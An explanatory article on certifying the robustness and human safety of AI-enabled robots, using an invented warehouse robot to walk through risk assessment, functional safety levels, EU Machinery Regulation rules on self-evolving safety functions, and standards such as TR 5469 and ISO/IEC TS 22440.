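# Certifying the robustness and human safety of AI-enabled robots, from training data to deployment

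## What it means to certify a robot that has learned its behaviour

An AI-enabled robot is a machine that moves in the physical world and relies on a learned model for perception, planning or control. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so engineers do not write out its behaviour as rules. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. To certify an AI-enabled robot, somebody has to state what it must do and somebody else has to find out whether it does it. Learned behaviour makes both jobs harder. From 20 January 2027, European law requires outside assessment of some of the learned parts that protect people.

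*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, traces how robot safety has grown in layers. For industrial robots, engineers analysed hazards and duplicated critical parts. Collaborative robots, which share space with workers, brought limits on force and pressure. For robots with learned behaviour, the new layers are monitoring during operation and the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

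### An invented warehouse robot

The example here is an invented warehouse robot with a wheeled base, one arm and several cameras. It fetches goods from shelves in aisles where staff also walk, and about ten people approach it per hour. The robot runs two learned models. One is a person detector, which triggers the robot to slow down when somebody is near and stop when somebody is very near. The other is a vision-language-action model, which picks the goods by turning camera images and an instruction in words ("put the blue box in the tray") into movements of the arm. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of control as next-token prediction, meaning that the model produces the next bit of movement much as a chatbot produces the next bit of text.

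The robot in the example has wheels, so with good brakes it stands still when it loses power. A legged robot falls over unless its controller keeps it upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this "fail-passive gap" as the reason industrial humanoids cannot yet reach end-to-end certification.

If the picking model fails, the robot usually drops a box, but if the person detector fails, it may drive into someone. Task models can also endanger people. For example, a vision-language-action model that misreads an instruction could steer the arm into a worker's space. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that such models must work behind certified safety mechanisms. Others would keep AI out of protection altogether, a position stated in the title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026).

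### The ordinary way to make a machine safe

Machine makers follow an established routine whose basic text is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition dates from 2010, and the draft revision ISO has circulated keeps the same iterative three-step method.

European law contains much the same routine. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health" and risk as the combination of an injury's probability and severity. The maker first sets out the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any readily foreseeable misuse. The maker then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and judges whether it needs reducing. Risk reduction follows a fixed order, in which the maker first removes the hazard by design or at least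 shrinks the risk, then guards against what remains, and finally warns users about the rest. The maker then goes through the list again, because a guard can introduce a new hazard.

For the warehouse robot, design means a light arm, rounded edges and a low top speed. Guarding means the person detector and the slowing and stopping it triggers. Warnings include floor markings, instructions and training. Design comes first because a light arm stays light whatever the cameras record, while the detector has to work at every approach. Warnings come last because floor markings help only people who notice them. Removing a risk through design also means that designers don't have to rely on a learned model to control it.

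A safety function is one whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. Slowing and stopping for people is a safety function, but lifting a box is not, even if the warehouse depends on it. Engineers grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, and the learned detector has to fit into that scheme somehow.

### Standards, tests and certificates

Buyers, workers and authorities need more than a maker's own risk assessment. They need something they can compare across products, and standards exist for that purpose. A standard is a document, written by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or test methods for repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. Winfield and Studley (2023) explain in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that regulators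 still rely on standards because they need a specification to measure against.

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing systems, but it does not go through the formal drafting and approval that a standard does. For mobile robots, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes test courses with rough terrain, stairs and doors, and builds the individual tests from wood so that others can copy them cheaply. A benchmark score can rank two robots, but deciding whether either is good enough also requires a limit to compare the score against. For personal care robots, ISO 13482 contains the safety requirements, and ISO/TR 23482-1 contains the methods for testing them.

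Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets stated requirements. Its forms include testing, inspection and certification, according to BSI, the British standards body. The assessor can be the maker (first party), a buyer or somebody else with an interest in the product (second party), or an independent organisation (third party). Only a third party can certify. Many lawful machines have no certificate, just the maker's own declaration.

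Pre-normative research supplies the measurements, test methods and limits that a committee needs before it can write a standard. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has done such work for the Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for designing buildings. It also developed a certified reference material for nanoparticles so that laboratories could compare their measurements. *Bridging Research, Innovation & Standardization* (2026), a training document from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes routes for researchers to contribute their results, including bringing them to a technical committee or putting them into a less formal workshop agreement.

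A certificate for the warehouse robot would mean very little unless researchers had first established how to measure the share of approaching people that a detector misses, and which misses lead to injury. A committee could then turn those findings into a test with a limit, an assessor could apply the test, and a certification body could sign the certificate.

### A robust robot can still hurt people

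A robot can easily have either robustness or human safety without the other. Robustness is how well a system keeps its required performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built on. Human safety means that people near the robot face no unacceptable risk of injury, or of harm from the strain of working with it.

Suppose one copy of the warehouse robot is not robust. It misses boxes under a flickering lamp and drops one box in four, but it hurts nobody because it is light and slow and stops well away from people. A second copy picks correctly in any light, but it is designed to pass people at full speed and swing its arm at head height. It may also feed a packing station at a pace the packer cannot sustain all day. The European Union treats that pace as a health and safety matter too. Makers must reduce fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, and the principles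 they must take into account include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate".

AI developers often confuse the two properties, according to Khlaaf (2023) in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Safety engineers ask what harm a system may do both when it meets its specification and when it fails. In Khlaaf's example of automated driving, a system requirement is that the car takes the correct lane for its turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Task scores are therefore weak evidence about injuries, and researchers have begun to build benchmarks around the difference between task performance and safety, including *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026).

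A robot's safety around people depends partly on how robust its person detector is. A detector that misses somebody in poor light lacks robustness, and the robot may hurt that person a moment later. A robot can also be too cautious to be useful. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) found complaints in industrial discussions that overly conservative stops reduce efficiency.

### Why learned behaviour resists the usual methods

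Learned components are hard to certify by classical methods because they have no complete specification, their errors depend on the input rather than on wear, and they change when their makers retrain them. Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing frameworks for robot safety suit deterministic systems in controlled environments. This is right about the environments, but "deterministic" is imprecise, because a model that no longer learns in use is also deterministic. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that an identical input to such a model always produces an identical output.

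A complete specification would give the right output for every possible input, but in practice engineers write less complete ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for cars whose learned part must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. The engineers checked the four-second threshold against braking distances. The requirement specifies exactly when to detect a pedestrian, but not what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody knows how to write such a description in terms of pixels. The system has to learn this from training images, which don't cover every case. *PCICF* (2025) repeats an example from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because pedestrians in the training data moved more slowly. A warehouse robot might similarly miss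 a worker riding on a pallet truck.

Some of this gap is due to neglect. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), the belief that machine learning is an entirely novel kind of software has led to "widespread abandonment of traditional requirements engineering". The criticism is fair, because the makers of the warehouse robot can write down the aisles, lighting, postures, clothing and vehicles it will meet, the distance at which it must detect a person, and the share of misses they will accept. The stated conditions of place, lighting, people, objects and tasks form the robot's operational domain, and an assessor can hold the maker to them. But even with these requirements in place, the rule the robot uses to recognise a person from pixels remains unwritten.

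Errors are the next problem. Brakes and relays fail through wear and chance, and makers can measure how often. Khlaaf holds that methods for such random failures suit neither software nor learned models, whose failures are systematic: the same flaw produces the same error whenever the triggering conditions return. Aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a rigorous development process. Pai nevertheless defines one for a learned model, by locating the chance in the inputs. Let P(x) be the probability that input x turns up, and let w(x) equal 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then, over all possible inputs,

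P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x).

The randomness here comes from the robot's surroundings, not from the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the person detector misses one in 1,000 people who walk upright and one in ten who crouch. If one approach in a hundred comes from a crouching person, the detector misses about two approaches in 1,000, which at ten approaches per hour is one miss in roughly 50 hours. The same robot, with no worn parts and no change to its code, is then moved to an aisle where staff pick from the bottom shelf and one approach in five comes from a crouching person. It now misses about 21 approaches in 1,000, or roughly one every five hours.

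A learned model's failure rate thus applies to the model in a particular place, which partly reconciles Pai with Khlaaf. The rate is meaningful, but it does not carry over to other places as a relay's does. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, add that assessors who work from design documents or code will struggle to catch failures that begin with a shift in the data. A draft specification for AI in safety-critical systems, ISO/IEC TS 22440, therefore includes a statistical assessment of performance. According to a blog post from the IET, the British engineering institution, this assessment requires representative data and explicit confidence levels.

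Retraining complicates certification over time. Replacing a worn brake with an identical one leaves the machine the same, whereas retraining can change all of a model's internal numbers at once. Engineers call it a negative flip when the old model was right about an input and the new one is wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) illustrates the term with pairs of predictions for the same image. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) notes that an update can break behaviour users relied on even when average accuracy improves. If the old person detector misses 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses 50, the update has halved the number of misses. But 20 of those 50 may show kneeling workers whom the old detector always found, and who have got used to a robot that stops for them.

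Negative flips are hard to prevent. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues at Fujitsu had to customise the training objective to suppress them for just one chosen class of car images. Retesting everything after each update is often impractical. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) lists the reasons: it can take too much computing or too long, or the training data may no longer be accessible. A maker can instead freeze the model at the point of sale, but then its mistakes can never be corrected.

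### What an assessor can examine at each stage

An assessor can learn little by inspecting a finished model, because it consists of a great many numbers, none of which stands for "person". The record of how the model was made is more informative. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) divides the lifecycle into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In practice, learning and verification alternate so closely that it is simpler to treat them as one stage, model development, which comes after data creation and before deployment.

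During data creation, people collect and label examples, such as images of staff in aisles for the person detector and recordings of arm movements for the picking model. An assessor can compare these examples with the operational domain and check whether they include crouching pickers, pallet trucks and the dim corner by the loading dock. Good records make this comparison much easier. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) suggests datasheets for robot data and "policy cards" for trained models. These would list the robot bodies, sensors, tasks, hazards and failure cases that training and evaluation covered.

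In model development, engineers train several versions, choose one and test it on examples not used to train it. The assessor can check that the test data stayed separate, that somebody wrote down the performance requirements before the results came in, and that errors are counted separately for different postures and lighting conditions rather than given as a single average. Even a flawless test record proves little about the robot. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that under AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about learned components, such arguments are meaningful only within the wider system and its operational context. For example, a detector that takes half a second to find a person may be quick enough for a slow robot but not for a fast one.

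Deployment covers the complete robot at work and everything that happens to it afterwards. The assessor can measure stopping distances, cover a camera, push a dummy into the aisle, and later read the incident reports and the log of software versions. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed such evidence in Manchester in September 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wanted simulation as well as physical trials, an explicit list of assumptions, and a safety case that starts early in design. They also expected tests to demonstrate that the safety system is independent of the AI. This would be hard to demonstrate for the invented warehouse robot, because its person detector is part of both the safety system and the AI.

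## Which robots the law requires an outside body to assess

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, usually called the Machinery Regulation, determines whether the warehouse robot's person detector needs an outside assessment. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The version first printed gives 14 January 2027, but the European Union published a correction in July 2023. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, confirms the corrected date.

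The regulation applies to companies that sell machines in the EU and to companies that build robots for their own warehouses. It exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so such a prototype doesn't need any of the assessments described here while it stays in the lab.

### How the law sorts machines

For most machines, the maker carries out the whole conformity assessment and signs a declaration. The exceptions are in Annex I of the regulation, which has two parts. Part B has 19 entries, including circular saws, presses and devices that detect people. A maker may still assess these products alone, but only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant legal requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes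 that a product following the standard meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

For the six entries in Part A, the maker must always use a notified body, an outside organisation designated under EU law to assess conformity. Four entries are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two concern systems with what the European Union calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers such systems sold separately as safety components, which can consist of software alone. The other covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the notified body has to assess only that system.

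The maker can choose one of three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every copy matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body assesses the maker's quality system. In unit verification, it examines each machine individually, which suits a one-off installation better than a fleet. In all three procedures, the body's identification number follows the CE marking, the maker's sign that the product meets EU law.

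Machine learning may not stay in Part A, because the Commission can move categories between the two parts. Part A is for products that present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four further conditions. Two of those conditions, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, fit machine learning well at present. If good standards are published, makers could argue for a move to Part B, where following the standards would remove the need for an outside assessor. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), stakeholders wanted existing categories reviewed for possible removal to balance any additions.

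### Why the detector may be inside and the arm outside

Under the regulation, a safety function has to serve a protective measure. The person detector performs a safety function, but the picking model does not as long as it only moves boxes. A learned policy that only moves the arm can therefore fall outside Part A, even if it is much larger and harder to predict than the detector.

Whether the law requires an outside assessment depends on how the maker intends to protect people. Suppose the maker trains the picking model to keep the arm away from staff, and the risk assessment relies on this instead of on a speed limit or a separate stop. The picking model then performs a safety function and belongs in Part A. The maker could instead add a conventional laser scanner that does all the stopping, and use the learned detector only to plan smoother routes. If the detector misses somebody, the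 robot takes a worse route but still stops. The law therefore gives makers a good reason to keep learned models out of safety functions, since they can then avoid the notified body.

The arm must still meet the technical requirements in Annex III of the regulation. For example, if its controller counts as self-evolving, the controller must not make the arm act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the arm at all times. But the maker alone judges whether the arm meets these requirements.

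A robot maker can also buy a detector that a notified body has already assessed. Including that detector does not by itself mean the robot needs a new outside assessment. This is sensible for a light curtain, which works much the same on any machine, but more questionable for a learned detector, whose failure rate does not carry over from one robot or warehouse to another. The robot's maker has to assess how the components interact, but no outside body has to check that assessment.

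### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The person detector in the example learned from images before sale, and its maker then froze it. Only a small subset of deployed AI systems keep learning in use, according to Intertek (2025), a testing company. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, the two machine-learning entries in Part A cover very little.

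The best argument for excluding frozen models is the regulation's wording. "Self-evolving" suggests behaviour that keeps changing by itself, whereas a frozen detector changes only when an engineer replaces it. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". *Control systems in the new regulation*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as distinct properties. And the regulation's preamble exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", which sounds like a frozen model.

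But that exemption continues with the words "and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Nobody programmed the detector's rule for recognising a person, so the detector arguably fails the second half of the test. The preamble's reasons for requiring outside assessment also include data dependency and opacity, and both remain after a model is frozen.

Annex III is another reason to count frozen models as self-evolving. It prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. A maker would struggle to rule out such changes in a detector that keeps retraining itself among warehouse staff. If only such detectors counted as self-evolving, the EU would be requiring outside assessment of products that hardly anyone could lawfully sell.

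Some assessors already take the broad view. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from the Danish Technological Institute (DTI), contains a working definition that includes models trained before they go into operation. DTI's certification body is a notified body under the old directive. Intertek argues that the risk comes from how a system acquired its behaviour, whether or not it is still learning. Both organisations sell assessments, so they stand to gain from a broad reading.

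The broad reading is nevertheless more convincing, because it fits the stated reasons for the rule and gives the rule a practical effect. It is also the safer assumption for a maker. An unnecessary assessment wastes money and time, which is a burden in a sector where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized. But a maker who wrongly relies on a self-declaration may end up with a whole fleet of robots that lack a compulsory assessment.

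The dispute matters most for detectors that the robot's maker builds in. If frozen models fall outside Part A, a separately sold detector would still be listed in Part B as a device that detects people, and its maker would need a notified body as long as no harmonised standard covers the learned part. A built-in detector would need no outside assessment, because Annex I does not list warehouse robots.

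Official guidance has not settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is drafting a guide to the regulation for the Commission. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions, which led the responsible subgroup's leader to write a base proposal for comment. On 5 November 2026 the Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a compliance software company. The Commission has confirmed that the guide is purely supportive, so even a finished chapter would not bind the courts.

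### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

Makers of AI-enabled machinery were also due to come under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Its own Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but apply to products under the laws in Section B only through those laws.

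*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are amendments it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

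The main argument for the change is that two laws could otherwise cover the same detector. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. A second, technical argument is that machinery assessors already examine the speed and brakes, which determine how quickly a detector must respond.

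Trade unions object. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's case, starting from an imagined forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague. In this example, no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They have a point, since the preamble to the new regulation lists three provisions of the AI Act that let makers fit AI checks into their existing procedures.

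They also complain that machinery will have no rules equivalent to the AI Act's until August 2028. This is partly true. The Machinery Regulation has requirements for self-evolving control systems, but nothing as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data. The EU regulation that moved machinery to Section B also postponed the high-risk duties for all products under Annex I to 2 August 2028, so machinery makers would have had to wait even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

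Under Section A, the duties would have started automatically on that date, but after the move to Section B they depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time and leaving nothing important out. Ståhl and Romani therefore want a clear timetable with milestones and a public account of how each safeguard will carry over. This seems reasonable, because the deadline alone doesn't guarantee that the rules will be on time or complete.

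The unions also worry about the meaning of "safety component". The new definition in the AI Act includes components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. The two union writers warn that any further narrowing could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. The warehouse robot's detector clearly meets the present definition. The picking model is mainly for automation, but the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a badly steered arm could do that.

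To be high-risk as a safety component, an AI system must also belong to a product that requires third-party assessment. The dispute about frozen models therefore affects this classification too. If frozen models are not self-evolving, a warehouse robot with a built-in detector requires no third-party assessment, so its detector is not high-risk. The robot would then avoid assessment by a notified body in 2027 and the new AI requirements in 2028. Out-Law's *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, but these concern the AI Act and cannot redefine a term in the Machinery Regulation.

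### Which standards a maker can use

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, even if the standards bodies have already published it. For example, the public inquiry on EN 50742, the planned cybersecurity standard for machinery, ended in February 2026. According to European Commission minutes, the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October and were trying to speed up its citation so that makers could rely on it by January 2027.

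Standards for AI are further behind. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The standards for the AI Act were also late, and the EU gave this as a reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, until machinery has its own AI standards, a high-risk system that follows standards cited under the AI Act is presumed to conform to the Annex III requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". But the delegated acts that will add most of those requirements do not exist yet, so it is unclear how much the presumption covers before they apply. Ståhl and Romani argue more generally that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection missing from the law.

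Existing machinery standards will fill only part of the gap. Committees and consultants have been checking around 670 of them against the new regulation, and the European Commission plans to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A maker might then be able to rely on a standard for the robot's emergency stop but not for its person detector. France told the expert group that even the draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment, would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical, whereas the regulation mandates physical barriers.

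Standards are voluntary, so a maker can still sell a robot when no standard exists. The maker can choose another technical solution and show in the technical file that it meets Annex III. For a learned detector, a notified body must then judge that evidence without an agreed test or limit to compare it with.

### The warehouse robot on three sale dates

The table applies these rules to the warehouse robot with its built-in, frozen person detector, assuming the Commission meets its 2028 deadline.

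| Date of sale | Machinery law in force | Who assesses the detector | High-risk AI requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Directive of 2006 | The maker | None |
| February 2027 | Machinery Regulation | A notified body if frozen models count as self-evolving, otherwise the maker | None |
| September 2028 | Machinery Regulation with delegated acts | As in February 2027 | Those in the delegated acts, if frozen models count as self-evolving |

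Which rules apply depends on when the maker first supplies the individual robot. A dealer who buys a robot in December 2026 may resell it in March 2027 under the old rules, but an identical robot that the maker first supplies in February 2027 must meet the new ones. Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. In the European Commission's view, makers can cover those requirements with a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

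A notified body that assesses the detector in February 2027 will apply Annex III as it stands. It can ask how the maker established the limits of the safety function, and whether errors in the control logic could lead to a hazardous situation. Eighteen months later, the maker may need a further assessment against the requirements that the delegated acts add.

The AI Act's rules would have been less strict for existing designs. The Act lets makers keep selling new copies of a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if the first copy was on the market before those duties began and the design has not changed significantly. The European Union has not said whether the delegated acts for machinery will include a similar exception. Without one, even an unchanged robot would have to meet the added requirements from August 2028.

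### Outside the European Union

The United Kingdom will have two regimes. According to a UK Parliament document, the EU regulation will apply directly in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027, so the same learned safety functions will need a notified body there. Great Britain still uses its Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which implemented the old EU directive. The UK Government intends to keep accepting the CE marking and to introduce measures similar to the EU's, but only "when Parliamentary time allows". Until then, using machine learning in a safety function does not create an equivalent duty to bring in an outside body for a maker who sells only in Great Britain.

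In the United States, no federal law requires an outside body to assess a warehouse robot's learned safety functions before sale. Employers are legally required to keep the workplace safe, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces this duty. The robot safety standards are voluntary, although buyers often require compliance by contract. China requires certification for some product groups, but its certification mark for robots, CR, began as a voluntary scheme in which certification bodies assess the product.

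Medical robots come under the EU's medical device law, which remains in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. From 2 August 2028, the Act's high-risk duties will therefore apply directly to medical robots that qualify as high-risk.

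## Separating the safety functions from the learned parts

A notified body that examines the warehouse robot's person detector has to judge whether it is reliable enough. Machine makers already have a discipline for such judgements, called functional safety. It covers the part of a machine's safety that depends on control systems working correctly, such as a stop that triggers when somebody comes close, but not rounded edges or floor markings. Its two main standards are ISO 13849, which is specific to machinery, and IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes IEC 61508 as a basic standard for all kinds of industry.

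### From a hazard to a failure rate

The work starts from a hazard, such as the moving robot crushing somebody against a shelf. The maker then defines a safety function to control that hazard, including what triggers the function, what state the robot must reach and when it may move again. For the warehouse robot, the function could be to brake to a standstill when a person is in its path and stay stopped until the path is clear.

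The maker must then decide how reliable this function has to be. Under ISO 13849-1, this depends on three judgements: whether the injury would be serious, whether people are often near the hazard, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. A loaded robot can break bones, and about ten people approach it per hour, but an alert person can usually step aside from a machine moving at walking pace. The required performance level is therefore d. In a dead-end aisle with no room to escape, it would be e, the highest level.

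Each performance level represents a range of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. For functions in frequent use, the two scales correspond as follows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Ceiling, as one failure in | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours | None |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours | SIL 1 |
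| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours | SIL 2 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours | SIL 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which machinery standards do not use.

Engineers determine which level a design reaches from whether it has one channel or two, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of such failures its self-checks detect, and whether a single cause could disable both channels. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by engineers at Siemens, illustrates the calculation with a conventional emergency stop. The stop button and its connections contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller, with its input and output modules, contributes another 5. Together they fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours, well within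 level e. The two contactors that cut the power add to this failure rate, by an amount engineers calculate from the number of switching cycles such parts survive.

### What these numbers mean for a learned detector

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses one approaching person in 1,000. With ten approaches an hour, that is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 misses per hour, or one every 100 hours. The limit for level d is 0.000001 per hour, so the detector's miss rate is 10,000 times too high. To get below the limit, it would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million.

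The comparison is imperfect because the ceilings are meant for random hardware failures, whereas a learned model's failures are systematic. Functional safety standards assign no failure rate to systematic failures and instead require a disciplined development process, with stricter methods at higher levels. An assessor therefore cannot enter 0.01 into the formulas of ISO 13849. The maker cannot rely on the prescribed process either, because that process starts from a complete specification, which the detector doesn't have.

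A miss exposes one person, whereas a failed relay exposes everyone who approaches until somebody repairs it. If a relay failure went unnoticed for an eight-hour shift, it would leave 80 approaches unprotected. A stop function failing at the highest rate level d allows would then average 0.00008 unprotected approaches per hour. The learned detector would still average about 125 times as many.

The gap is large by either measure. The maker can try to close it by improving the detector, or protect people in a way that does not depend on the detector.

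### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report on using AI in and around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged. It provides information but sets no requirements, and it notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. Its most useful part is an example scheme that classifies AI by role and by technology.

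The role determines the "usage level". The examples in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-relevant system and can make automatic decisions | A person detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-relevant system without making such decisions | A model that looks for signs of brake wear |
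| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps write the code for the stop |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps write the code for a wear display |
| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A detector that slows the robot early, while a laser scanner does the stopping |
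| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | A picking model on a separate computer, behind an independent guard |

The technology falls into one of three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards, such as a simple formula whose numbers an engineer chose by hand. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows an adequate set of methods. One product can contain technology from several classes. A neural network's software libraries may belong to Class I, while the trained model is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

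The person detector is at level A1. It might qualify for Class II if its maker can describe the operational domain precisely and support the claimed miss rate with tests. The vision-language-action model that picks the goods is harder to assess because it accepts free-form instructions and produces movements that nobody has listed in advance. Class III seems the realistic choice for it. Under TR 5469, a Class III model can be used only at level D, where existing standards are sufficient for any class of AI because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation.

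The maker has to do some work to get the picking model into level D. The report gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and a model that keeps swinging the arm towards staff would do that. The maker could design the guard for constant use, so that extra demands make no difference, and run it on hardware that the model cannot reach. If the model and the guard shared a computer, the case for level D would be weaker, unless the maker could show that the model cannot use up the guard's computing time or overwrite its memory.

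The boundary between levels C and D is easy to misjudge. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), an AI model helps operators understand a hydrogen leak by predicting how the gas spreads, while a conventional system independently handles the emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the model to level D. Level C seems the better fit, because TR 5469 puts AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction there, and an operator who trusts a wrong prediction could walk into the gas.

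### From a technical report to requirements

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, a successor to TR 5469, is meant to turn this material into something an assessor can apply. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Makers are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. BSI reports that the working group combines experts from the international committees for AI and for functional safety.

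The draft includes a lifecycle for AI components that covers fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical performance assessment, and monitoring. The IET blog post on the draft lists the new sources of faults that engineers have to analyse: gaps in the training data, data that drifts over time, limits in the model's design, and interactions between the robot and its surroundings. For the person detector, engineers would treat the absence of crouching people from the training images as a fault with a cause and a remedy, much as they treat a worn contact in a relay.

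None of the three parts was finished in autumn 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and the hydrogen paper from October still describes the specification as a committee draft. Reynolds & Moore, a consultancy with a voting member in the working group, warned in June that the content might change. Even after publication, a technical specification will not give a presumption of conformity in the EU, because it is not a harmonised standard. A notified body could still use it as a reference, which would be better than having no agreed method.

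### Putting a conventional guard around the model

The main alternative to certifying a learned model is to assume that it may do anything and build a guard that keeps the result safe. Industry is interested in this approach. For example, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) presents a safety architecture that the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed for Hitachi to integrate AI-based control into industrial robots.

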